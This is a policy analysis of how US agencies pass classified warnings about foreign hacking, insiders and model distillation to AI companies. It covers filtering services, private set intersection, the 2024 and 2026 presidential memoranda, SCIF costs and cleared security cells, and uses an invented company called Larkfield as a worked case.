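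In the invented Larkfield case, the hackers log in from outside through the contractor's FarDesk software with a stolen password. They don't need to send an email or make a Larkfield computer look up a hostile domain, so two of the three services would miss them. Netflow analysis could spot the two addresses they have already used and watch for the third, which the NSA could not safely put in an unclassified note. This is the best argument for secret filtering, because no other method would let Larkfield benefit from that address without learning it in advance. But some remote-access programs pass every connection through the software maker's servers. If FarDesk did this, Larkfield's records would show FarDesk's address instead of the hackers'.

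AI companies also rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. A filter on Larkfield's office internet connection would not cover a training system in someone else's data center. ECS could partly solve this. According to HSToday, netflow customers can send in records from across their organization, and the provider doesn't have to be their internet carrier, so Larkfield could export connection records from its cloud accounts. A cloud company could also seek accreditation and offer the filtering to its customers. But hackers can rent servers from the same cloud company, where addresses change hands quickly.

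Secret indicators would mostly fail to catch insiders. Linwei Ding copied Google's files to a personal cloud account, and no list of hostile domains would include a popular storage service. A filter might catch an employee who used a work computer to visit a website that a foreign intelligence service had set up for secret messages. But a careful employee would use a personal phone, and one who passed on methods from memory would create no network traffic to check.

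ECS is even less suited to stopping distillation. The queries come from outside, through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers, so DNS sinkholing and email filtering don't apply. Netflow analysis could flag queries from the address of a known proxy service, but honest customers may use the same proxy. The phone numbers, email addresses and payment cards behind the accounts would often be better clues, but ECS doesn't check a company's customer records.

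### What blocking reveals to the hackers

Hackers can test a filter to find out what is on its list. ECS was open to any US-based organization in 2021, so a foreign service could have set up a front company, subscribed and looked up its own domains. Any lookup that led to the provider's harmless server would have shown that someone had identified the domain. Hackers already inside a customer's network could have learned the same thing when their software reached one domain but not another.

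The spies would still have to guess who had found the domain. ECS mixes classified and unclassified indicators, so they might think a security firm had found it, unless they had never used the domain.

The risk that hackers discover a domain is listed grows with the number of customers. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that hackers try a particular domain against any one customer and notice the block. If 40 companies use the filter and the chances are independent, the chance that hackers discover the listing within a month is about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). An agency therefore has a reason to keep its best indicators out of a popular service, which may help explain why that provider received so much public information.

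Netflow analysis is harder for hackers to test because their connection still works. But the theft can continue until someone at the company responds to the alert.

### What an alert lets the company investigate

If the provider tells Larkfield only that it blocked something, Larkfield's staff won't know which server to examine, and the hackers might have another way out that isn't on the list. To investigate, the staff need to know at least which server was involved and when the block happened.

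Those details can reveal the indicator. If the server made 30 connections in the minute before the alert, the hostile address is probably one of the 30. If a second alert concerned another server, and the two sets of connections had only one address in common, Larkfield could identify the hostile address. Sinkholing can reveal even more, because Larkfield's records may show both the domain and the provider's odd reply. An agency that wants customers to investigate alerts has to accept that they will sometimes discover an indicator.

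This would often be a reasonable tradeoff, because Larkfield would learn an address only after it had appeared in Larkfield's own logs. An alert identifying the server running FarDesk could lead staff to Orrin Cooling's account within a day.

The limits on reporting also prevent the government from following up. DHS would learn that an indicator had matched somewhere in the information technology industry, but not at which company, so the FBI couldn't offer Larkfield a briefing. Only the provider would know both the company and the indicator. Larkfield could agree in advance to let the provider give Larkfield's name to the FBI after a match with a suspected state operation. This should be Larkfield's choice, because some companies might join only if the government can't identify them.

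A company also has to trust the provider's security. AT&T was an ECS provider in 2021, and the Chinese group Salt Typhoon later broke into its network. The accounts described earlier don't mention ECS equipment, which has its own protections, but an AI company could still reasonably hesitate to give a carrier a record of every connection its servers make.

### Comparing two lists without showing either

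Two parties can use cryptography to compare secret lists without a provider that can read them. The method, private set intersection, relies on calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse. Suppose Larkfield wants to know whether any addresses in its logs are on an NSA list. Larkfield chooses a secret number *a*, and the NSA chooses a secret number *b*. Both use the same public function *H* to turn each address into an element of a suitable mathematical group.

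1. Larkfield calculates *H(x)ᵃ* for each address *x* in its logs and sends the results to the NSA, which can't recover the addresses without *a*.
2. The NSA raises each result to the power *b* and returns *H(x)ᵃᵇ* in the same order. It also sends *H(y)ᵇ* for each address *y* on its own list.
3. Larkfield raises the NSA's values to the power *a*, which gives *H(y)ᵃᵇ*. If one of these equals a value from the second step, the same address is on both lists.

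Larkfield learns which of its addresses are on the NSA's list and how long the list is, but not the other addresses on it. The NSA learns only how many addresses Larkfield checked. In ECS, by contrast, the provider's cleared staff can read the indicators.

This method could be most useful against distillation. An AI company could check its customers' email addresses and phone numbers against a secret list of those that foreign operators use, without giving its customers' details to the government. But the method finds only exact matches, so an operator could avoid it by opening accounts with new details.

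It also doesn't prevent someone from testing addresses against the list. The older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so someone who could check them all would recover the NSA's entire list. With a limit of a million checks a day, that would take almost 12 years, and most of the addresses would be out of date long before then. But hackers inside Larkfield's systems might need to check only their own 200 addresses, which any practical limit would allow. The two sides could reverse the roles so that only the NSA saw the matches. The NSA would then learn of any hostile address on its list that appeared in Larkfield's logs, but it would again have to decide whether warning the company was worth the risk to the source.

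## What are US agencies told to share with AI companies, and what has arrived?

Two presidents have ordered agencies to help AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies. President Biden's order of October 2024 told agencies to give developers timely intelligence, according to the White House's summary. President Trump replaced it in June 2026 with an order that requires agencies to form partnerships with AI companies but lets the agencies decide whether to share intelligence. Officials and outside experts have described some cooperation, but they haven't revealed what any company learned from it, how quickly, or whether it helped the company find a spy.

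### What the 2024 memorandum required

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, made it US policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence threats. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a fact sheet issued the same day, described collection on rivals' operations against American AI as "a top-tier intelligence priority". It said the memorandum directed agencies to give developers the "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" they needed to protect their inventions.

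An order to share counterintelligence information with AI companies would be a big change, because the rules on tearlines let an agency leave all of it out. But the public text of NSM-25 contains no such explicit order. It promises companies "appropriate Government assistance" when necessary, which is vague. The order may be in the memorandum's classified annex, in which case most of the companies it was supposed to help couldn't read it or complain if an agency ignored it. Or the fact sheet may have made a general policy sound firmer than it was.

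The public text is more specific about what agencies had to find out. National Security Council staff and ODNI had 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes to help detect spying on AI and chip companies. ODNI had 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. Agencies then had to take "all steps, as appropriate" to reduce those risks. Warning a company would be an obvious step, but an agency could decide it wasn't appropriate.

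NSM-25 also directed the Defense Department, CISA, the FBI and the NSA to publish unclassified guidance on known threats to AI systems "where appropriate". It made the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, the main point of contact for telling a developer that its model could seriously harm the public. The public text includes no equivalent contact for warning a developer that it had a spy.

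One provision could make agencies more reluctant to share. It told the military, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider, when deciding what to declassify, that AI systems can extract new information from redacted and anonymized data. An analyst who sanitizes the Larkfield report should therefore expect Country X to run the text through a model, together with everything else the United States has released, to work out where the information came from. This raises the risk to the source even when a warning looks harmless to a human reader.

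It is unclear how fully agencies carried out NSM-25. The 90-day review was due on January 22, 2025, two days after Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office but left NSM-25 in force for another 16 months. Several agencies had to report to the president each year on what they had done, but the memorandum didn't require them to publish the reports.

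### What the 2026 memorandum changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, replaced NSM-25. Section 4(c) requires the secretaries of defense and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, by October 3, 2026, to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include sharing threat intelligence" and "assisting with personnel vetting". They may also include security research, protection for data centers, technical support like that given to defense contractors, and joint exercises in which a team attacks AI systems to find weaknesses.

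| Subject | NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerships with AI companies against spying | No specific requirement | Mandatory within 120 days, if companies are willing |
| Giving companies intelligence | Mandatory according to the fact sheet; the public text promises only "appropriate" assistance | Optional |
| Help with vetting staff | Not mentioned | Optional |
| Unclassified guidance on threats to AI | Mandatory "where appropriate" | Not mentioned |
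| Collecting intelligence on spying against AI companies | Mandatory review of priorities | Not mentioned; agencies must prioritize foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States |
| Reporting on the work | Mandatory every year, to the president | No report on the partnerships |

An agency could comply with NSPM-11 by doing joint research with a few companies and never warning any of them. The new memorandum does more than NSM-25 to ensure that an AI company has a contact at the NSA, but less to ensure that the NSA tells the company anything. This may not have been intended. The White House's fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, criticized NSM-25 for imposing "ideological mandates" and making the military dependent on single vendors, but didn't object to sharing intelligence with companies.

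The change in collection priorities could matter as much as the change in sharing. Collecting intelligence on foreign AI will sometimes uncover spying, for example by revealing that the developer of a new Chinese model copied from Claude. But an agency that concentrates on China's AI development could miss Chinese efforts to recruit people in California. NSPM-11's classified annex, which was due in early September, may cover this.

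Section 4(c) also leaves out the FBI, the agency most likely to know about a suspect employee. The FBI can still warn companies under its existing powers. But a company might have to deal with one agency about hackers and another about insiders, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable".

Technical support may prove to be the most useful item on the list. The NSA now offers its free protective DNS only to companies with defense work. NSPM-11 could give the NSA a reason to extend such services to AI companies without defense contracts, and nobody at those companies would need a clearance to use them.

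Partnerships could also save time. In the Larkfield example, the note naming the contractor arrived on March 15. If the NSA had its own contact at Larkfield, the note would have arrived on March 12, because the NSA wouldn't have had to wait two days for an FBI agent to notice the report and another day for the FBI to deliver the note. The ally would still have needed five days to approve the addresses. The NSA could still refuse to release anything, because NSPM-11 leaves agencies' legal powers over classified information unchanged.

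### What followed the October deadline

The closest thing to a public follow-up came on December 8, nine weeks after the deadline. The NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people", and that it was "collaborating with the labs" on a collective defense, according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The published quotations don't mention NSPM-11 or any particular partnership.

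According to the Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report, the statement also appeared to respond to news stories that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that AI companies had paused such work under pressure. The NSA denied that it was slowing down technology, but as DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, it didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research. The statement is good evidence that the NSA and the companies are in contact but weak evidence that warnings are getting through, because an agency that wants to look helpful has a reason to emphasize its cooperation.

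Four days before the deadline, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control over the companies' models: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), a detailed summary of the accord, does not mention intelligence on foreign spies.

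The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). In December it agreed with the six companies that they would hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with control standards and board reviews due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

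The task force could still help with warnings because of who runs it. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Clayton is also one of the four officials who must develop partnerships under NSPM-11, and he can settle disputes between agencies over tearlines. Few people are better placed to hear from a company that it isn't getting useful warnings and to act on it. But Clayton also has a legal duty to protect sources and methods, and there is no sign that the task force has taken up the problem of warnings.

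### What companies are known to have received

Most of the public evidence that warnings reach AI companies comes from brief remarks. In 2024 the NSA said that its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with companies against foreign hacking, was pursuing a new effort with "select AI firms", according to The Washington Times (2025). It is unclear which companies took part or whether the effort was related to NSM-25.

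The fullest description of this sharing came from outside the government. In May 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the House Judiciary Committee about "early efforts" to share threat intelligence with AI companies. Toner said intelligence agencies were looking for "unclassified ways" to make sure that a company knew when state hackers had tried to get in and could defend itself. Toner compared this to the help that defense contractors and critical infrastructure operators get, and recommended expanding the efforts.

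Toner's account fits the inspectors general's finding that the Defense Department gave companies no classified indicators in 2023 or 2024. The NSA's early work with AI companies therefore probably relied on unclassified material, or on conversations that the inspectors didn't count as sharing indicators. Toner's phrase "trying to find" suggests that officials didn't always succeed in warning companies.

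None of these accounts reveals what a warning contained. The NSA might have told a company that hackers were using a particular employee's password, or only that China was interested in AI. The accounts also don't reveal how long the warnings took to arrive, or whether anyone at a company searched a server, changed a password or questioned an employee because of one. The main exception is the September 2026 advisory, which anyone can read. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that agencies described Chinese distillation in the advisory as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted".

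The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that nothing important has arrived. A company that caught a spy after a secret warning would have good reasons not to announce it, and the people who heard the warning may have signed nondisclosure agreements. The NSA might also want the foreign intelligence service to think the company found the spy on its own.

There is some reason to think this sharing wasn't working well in 2025. The security firm Gladstone AI concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier AI company. It based this on interviews with researchers, executives, intelligence officers and hackers, which is much weaker evidence than finding intruders in a company's systems. If Gladstone was right, the agencies may have failed to share what they knew in time. But it's also possible that they didn't know about the penetrations, or that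 the companies couldn't act on what they heard.

Nicholas Andersen, a former Trump administration cyber official, told the same hearing that the government should consider treating AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure. Officials did not count AI companies and cloud providers as critical infrastructure when they last reviewed the list. Andersen argued that adding them would connect them with CISA and its information sharing. It could also strengthen their case for clearances through Homeland Security. But CISA has stopped using classified indicators, so the designation would mainly give companies better access to unclassified warnings.

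### A classified threshold for AI models

The government also keeps part of its AI policy secret from the companies it applies to. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, three days before NSPM-11. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order calls for a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and that the result decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The government asks developers to let it examine covered models for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. Participation is voluntary.

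The order doesn't define a covered model, so companies have to learn from officials where the threshold is. On August 4, the government discussed a voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has kept the framework private and that smaller AI companies are unhappy about this. In a September 9 letter, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

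It isn't public whether the framework includes the threshold itself or only the testing procedure. The NSA has a key role in the testing program, and its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). A company that wasn't at the White House meeting may have to ask the government about its model or submit the model for testing.

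Companies in the program could work out roughly where the threshold is without reading anything classified. Suppose a company saves eight versions of a model during training, each more capable than the last, and at least the final one crosses the threshold. The government's answers to three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the first version that does. A company outside the program gets no such answers, so secrecy disadvantages small developers more than large ones.

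The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Its tasks might reveal which kinds of attack worry the NSA most, and a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fail them. But the government could keep the tasks classified and still publish a plain description of the threshold, much like a tearline, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.

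The order's main provision for giving threat information back to companies and other defenders is an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a center for information about AI-related flaws and threats. The Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director had until July 2 to form it. The Congressional Research Service thought it could strengthen infrastructure companies' defenses if its intelligence was timely and specific enough to act on. But the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. The clearinghouse also seems better suited to software flaws than to recruitment.

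The Congressional Research Service warned that hackers might target federal systems that held sensitive details of AI models and data on cyber threats in one place. In November 2026, Nextgov reported a hack of an unclassified intelligence system at the CIA and ODNI. Before agreeing to a partnership, a company might reasonably ask how an agency will protect the information it is asking for.

### When the government distrusts the company

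Political disputes can also affect which companies get warnings. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

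NSPM-11 could add to the effect of such a dispute. It directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This closely resembles the argument the appeals court accepted, though NSPM-11 doesn't name Anthropic.

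Agencies may make exceptions of up to a year, and "threat intelligence sharing" is one of the permitted grounds. The phrase could cover warnings to the company, reports from the company, or both. Because the rule is about contracts, its effect on warnings depends on how they would normally reach the company.

| Kind of warning | Does the company normally need a government contract? | What happens if its contracts end |
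|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | No | Nothing changes |
| Unclassified note from the FBI | No | The rules still allow it, though officials may be less willing |
| Emergency read-in | No | The rules still allow it |
| Regular classified briefings for cleared staff | Usually | The company may lose the usual basis for its clearances |
| NSA services for defense contractors | Usually | The company may need an exception or a partnership under section 4(c) |

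An exception would therefore matter most for classified briefings, but it would last only a year without renewal. Clearing a contractor's employee for Top Secret information took about eight months in early 2025. If a company started clearing a new head of security on the day an exception began, that person would have about four months of access before the agency had to renew the exception.

Agency heads may also hesitate to make exceptions because they must personally report each one in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. They don't have to report deciding against one, so an agency head who expects the White House to dislike a company could avoid an argument by letting the contract end. The company might not know which warnings it had missed.

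The dispute over Claude doesn't justify withholding a warning about foreign spies. A stolen copy of Claude would be just as useful to a foreign service whether or not Anthropic had a Pentagon contract. The dispute would make a warning riskier only if officials thought Anthropic was likely to expose the source. The appeals court accepted an argument about Anthropic's influence over its own models, which has little to do with whether its staff can keep a secret.

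Distrust also affects whether a company wants the government's help. NSPM-11 applies only to "willing" companies, and a company that is suing the Pentagon might not want another part of the same department looking through its logs. The NSA adds to the distrust by offering protection while seeking access to every model and, according to the December news reports, pressuring companies over their research. A security team could reasonably wonder whether NSA staff looking for Chinese hackers would also report on its researchers' work.

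Anthropic hasn't been shut out completely. It attended the August meeting on the testing framework and signed the accord four days after losing in the appeals court. The agencies' September advisory also covered the copying of its models at length. But the NSA's December statement referred only to "the labs", so it is unclear whether Anthropic gets the same warnings as its competitors.

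## Should AI companies have classified rooms and cleared security teams?

A few cleared staff with access to a secure room would help an AI company most when an agency will share a secret with the company but won't release it more widely. They would be a poor substitute for warnings that the whole security team can read. OpenAI and Anthropic already employ people to manage clearances, but mainly for government contracts.

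### What the proposals would build

In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked the White House for classified and unclassified channels between leading AI companies and the intelligence agencies, and for faster clearances. It compared the channels to information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which companies in an industry exchange warnings. The companies would also report foreign misuse of their models. Anthropic didn't specify who inside a company would receive the classified information or how they would act on it. The administration's AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI that July. But in February 2026, a CISA official said there was no timeline for creating it, according to the think tank FDD (2026).

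An older plan, *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* (Knake, 2018), proposed that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) run a classified computer network for banks, power companies and other vital industries. It would be similar to DIBNET-S, the Pentagon's existing network, which gives defense contractors intelligence on threats to them. Companies would tell DHS what they needed to know. Officials would check that each request concerned security rather than commercial advantage, then ask the intelligence agencies to collect the information. Under the plan, chief executives and directors wouldn't need clearances or US citizenship, whereas the current rules for contractors require a company's senior manager to be cleared.

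Another Council on Foreign Relations article argues that the contractors' network proved most valuable for letting participants work together, a benefit its creators hadn't expected. AI companies might likewise gain more from privately comparing the attacks they see than from reading the NSA's reports.

Other proposals would create a central office. In *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino propose that ODNI combine classified intelligence with reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center collects from industry, then send warnings to companies at suitable levels of classification. The model is the Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative, which gives infrastructure companies classified briefings, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. Rosen and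 Covino also want a reserve of cleared experts whom the government can call on in a crisis. The reserve might be able to lend an engineer to a company with no cleared staff.

Hersman goes further and proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center with its own secure rooms, classified computers and staff. A small group of cleared experts from government and the companies would work there. Other company staff would get one-time access to the most sensitive matters. Otherwise, they would rely on tearlines, which are versions of reports written for release at a lower classification, and on reports whose classification is lowered on a schedule. Hersman designed the center mainly to stop people from using AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so warnings about theft might not be its top priority.

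Feith proposes a "counterintelligence threshold", which a company would cross once its technology became an obvious target for foreign spies. The government would then offer the company a named contact, better intelligence and voluntary security assessments. Stricter duties would apply only if the company received classified information or other special access. The largest AI companies must have crossed any such threshold already, so the proposal would matter more to a startup that makes a sudden breakthrough. Feith notes that the government has no systematic way to tell when that happens.

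*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND, 2025) compares this kind of cooperation with stricter approaches. It describes three systems that hold companies to security standards, through a law, federal purchasing rules or an industry body. In a fourth model, companies regulate themselves and the government helps with intelligence, testing and staff vetting. The researchers rated this model lowest for security because it improves only some areas, and only at companies that choose to take part. Feith would combine the two approaches, with the government providing classified intelligence and the companies meeting serious standards for access and monitoring. An agency would have more reason to share secrets with a company if it knew how well the company protected its own.

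Mitch and colleagues also suggest sharing intelligence in stages. One lead agency sends every AI company a tearline about an attack. The companies search for signs of it and report back, even if they find nothing. The agency then gives more details to those that found something. In the invented Larkfield case, the NSA could first ask which companies have contractors that use FarDesk. If only Larkfield and one other company said yes, the NSA could give those two the specific note and tell the others nothing more. This approach needs no secure room, but it fails if a company searches badly and reports that it is safe.

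### What it takes to build a SCIF

ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires an accredited SCIF for compartmented information, such as the NSA's original report. A company can keep Secret material, such as the tearline about Larkfield, in a simpler approved space.

The company first needs a government sponsor. According to Adamo Security, which builds these rooms, the sponsor is the agency that has given the company a classified contract or plans to. The paperwork for that contract must call for a SCIF. The government then assigns an accrediting official, who has to approve the project before construction starts. ODNI's 20-page *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist* helps this official set the minimum security requirements.

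An AI company that wants a classified room only to hear about spies has no contract to justify it, which is the same obstacle it faces in getting a facility clearance. But ODNI's directive lets the head of an intelligence agency accredit SCIFs and doesn't mention contracts. The NSA might therefore be able to sponsor a room as part of a partnership under NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, if the agency's lawyers found a basis other than a contract for giving the company access.

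The room has to prevent eavesdropping and contain the faint electronic signals that computers give off. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) explains that everyone who works on the construction must be a US citizen, and some need clearances. The consultancy puts the cost at around $500 per square foot for large SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000. At these rates, a 600-square-foot room would cost Larkfield between $210,000 and a little over $600,000. If Larkfield hired two people at $200,000 a year each to run it, their salaries could exceed the room's cost within two years.

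A leading AI company can easily afford a classified room, but it can't get one quickly. Plante Moran says that accreditation usually takes six to 18 months, on top of planning and construction. Even if Larkfield had already built the room and applied for accreditation on March 3, a six-month process would have ended about five months after the hackers expected to reach the model weights.

The requirements may also change, so a company that builds a room now may have to rebuild it later. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered all SCIFs in the country to meet ODNI's current standard by the end of 2028, according to the trade group SIA (2026). A memo of May 4, 2026 withdrew the compliance plan, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. The existing technical rules still apply, but a revision is coming, and rooms already accredited won't be exempt from it.

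Renting is often better for a company that expects only a few briefings a year. Plante Moran reports that some owners now lease accredited space or offer it by subscription. Companies may also be able to use one room for several agencies, because ODNI's directive generally requires SCIFs to be available to other intelligence agencies. A room that an AI company built for one agency's contract could therefore host an NSA briefing.

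### Who already has cleared staff

Much of the public evidence comes from job advertisements. In August 2025, OpenAI advertised for someone to design and run "multiple SCIFs" and manage staff clearances in San Francisco, Washington and New York (*Head of Industrial Security*, 2025). A later advertisement, *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, describes similar work for intelligence and military customers. These advertisements show what OpenAI planned, but they don't prove that it has an accredited room. OpenAI does have cleared staff, who will stay "in the loop" when the military uses its models, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

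Anthropic holds facility clearances. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, says the company's industrial security team manages them, along with contracts that involve compartmented information. The person hired would be the team's second member. Judging by the hiring figures Ma cites, Anthropic has assigned far more people to catching spies than to managing clearances. An earlier advertisement, *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, linked the job to testing models for weapons risks alongside government agencies.

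Google has more experience with classified work. Mitch and colleagues report that it already handles classified data, and an industry expert told them that Google and Microsoft take part in classified intelligence sharing. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks. Meta and Anthropic weren't among the eight. Meta may still have cleared staff, and a company on the list may do its classified work in government buildings rather than its own.

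Nearly all of this serves government customers. The clearest exception is in OpenAI's 2025 advertisement for a head of industrial security, whose duties include learning of "potential threats" from the government and passing the information securely to the right internal teams. OpenAI has also asked for a clearance in its advertisement for an insider-threat investigator. Neither advertisement shows that the people who guard OpenAI's models have received a secret warning. But these companies already have much of what they would need to receive one, and adding a few defenders to an existing program would be far quicker than starting a new one.

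### How a cleared team would handle a warning

Suppose Larkfield has a SCIF (a room approved for handling classified information) and four cleared employees: the head of security, a lawyer, an analyst who investigates intrusions, and an engineer who knows the login systems. They would receive classified warnings and turn them into instructions for everyone else at the company.

The NSA issues its report on March 6 and briefs the cell the next day. It names Orrin Cooling and FarDesk but withholds the three internet addresses until its ally agrees to share them. Before the meeting ends, the cell and the briefer agree to have the six data-center contractors checked first, as in the earlier example. Engineers who know nothing about the NSA's report start the check that afternoon and reach Orrin's account by March 10. By comparison, the urgent unclassified note arrived on March 15, or March 12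 if the NSA had its own contact at Larkfield.

The cell would lose this advantage if the NSA released Orrin's name immediately and sent the addresses later. An unclassified note could then arrive about as early as the briefing, and everyone could read it. The cell is most valuable when the NSA won't release the name at all.

The cell could also use the secret addresses without putting them on Larkfield's network. Larkfield's logs aren't classified, so the analyst could carry a copy into the SCIF and search it on an approved classified computer. If Larkfield recorded two billion connections a day at 100 bytes each, 30 days of records would total six terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The drive would generally have to stay in the room afterward. If the cell brought in new records every day, it could notice the hackers' reserve address about a day after they first used it. It couldn't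 block that address, but it could order a closer look at the server involved if the NSA approved the wording of the order.

The aim is for the engineers to find their own evidence. If they discover that someone logged in to Orrin's account at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar address, they can discuss it with anyone, call Orrin and hire outside investigators, because the fact comes from Larkfield's logs. The cell's members still can't confirm that they had expected it.

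| Stage | What the cell does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Learns about Orrin and FarDesk | Nobody in the room knows how FarDesk connects to the data center, and they can't explain to the colleague who does why they are asking |
| Searching logs in the SCIF | Compares the records with the secret addresses | Larkfield didn't keep the records it needs |
| Giving the order | Chooses an instruction with a true, ordinary reason | The order is too vague to help or so precise that it reveals the secret |
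| Checking the results | Asks the engineers what they found | They report that Orrin's account looks normal, and the cell's follow-up questions show that it isn't |
| Removing the hackers | Lets the engineers act on their own evidence | The engineers close one way in, while the cell knows of another it can't mention |

The fourth failure is especially likely, because hackers with the right password may log in at normal hours. The cell could have a second engineer recheck all six contractors. This would look like ordinary quality control but take up to three more days.

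Unusual orders can also reveal that a secret warning has arrived. If the cell orders searches only after such warnings, employees will soon notice the pattern, and one of them may be a spy. The cell could hide these searches among routine ones. If it ordered one search a week and four of the year's 52 followed a warning, the chance that any particular search did so would be only about 8%. At three working days each, the searches would take 156 days of staff time a year, less than one full-time job. The routine searches might also find intruders that no agency knew about.

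Some secrets don't require any of this. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical data, which companies can often get elsewhere, and too few of the broader assessments that could guide executives. If an agency warned Larkfield's head of security that a foreign service had made stealing the company's weights a top priority, Larkfield could spend more on defenses without sending engineers on a disguised search, though the finance chief might still need a briefing.

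### What the arrangement could cost

Relying on secret warnings gives the government more power over a company, because officials can withdraw its access. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a reason to take this risk seriously. Even OpenAI, which signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, said it had asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to settle the dispute.

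Hersman would bar the government from using information that companies share as grounds for punishing them, and would give some legal protection to companies that act in good faith. This would make it safer for a company to share information, but an agency could still end the company's access after an unrelated dispute. A stronger rule would let an agency remove a company's cleared defenders only for a security reason stated in writing, and would let the company appeal. The company should also keep paying for its own monitoring, so that losing the briefings wouldn't leave it defenseless.

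Classified rooms could also favor large companies. Plante Moran notes that small contractors can't win classified work without a SCIF and can't justify building one without the work. Mitch and colleagues write that newer AI companies may lack the infrastructure that Google has. A small developer with an important model could miss a warning that its larger rivals received. Hersman's center could solve part of this problem by giving several companies access to one facility, but they would still need cleared people to send there. Knake suggested letting DHS keep the fees it charges companies for clearances. This would pay for more clearances but might again favor richer companies.

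More secrecy inside companies would cause its own problems. Engineers who later learn that managers gave them only part of the reason for an order may trust the next order less. An executive might also cite classified information to justify a decision really made to save money, and uncleared employees and directors couldn't check. CSET, the Georgetown center where Helen Toner works, warns that excessive government secrecy about advanced AI could cause international mistrust. Its warning is about secrecy over what AI models can do, not about spies, but people could easily start using a channel built for one kind of secret to share the other.

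The company could limit its cell to foreign spying and sabotage, and have the lawyer keep a classified record of each order and the reason for it. A cleared reviewer from outside the company could then check whether managers had misused the secrecy. If the agencies agreed, the company could also publish how many secret briefings it received each year, which would show the public roughly how much the channel was used without revealing any warning.

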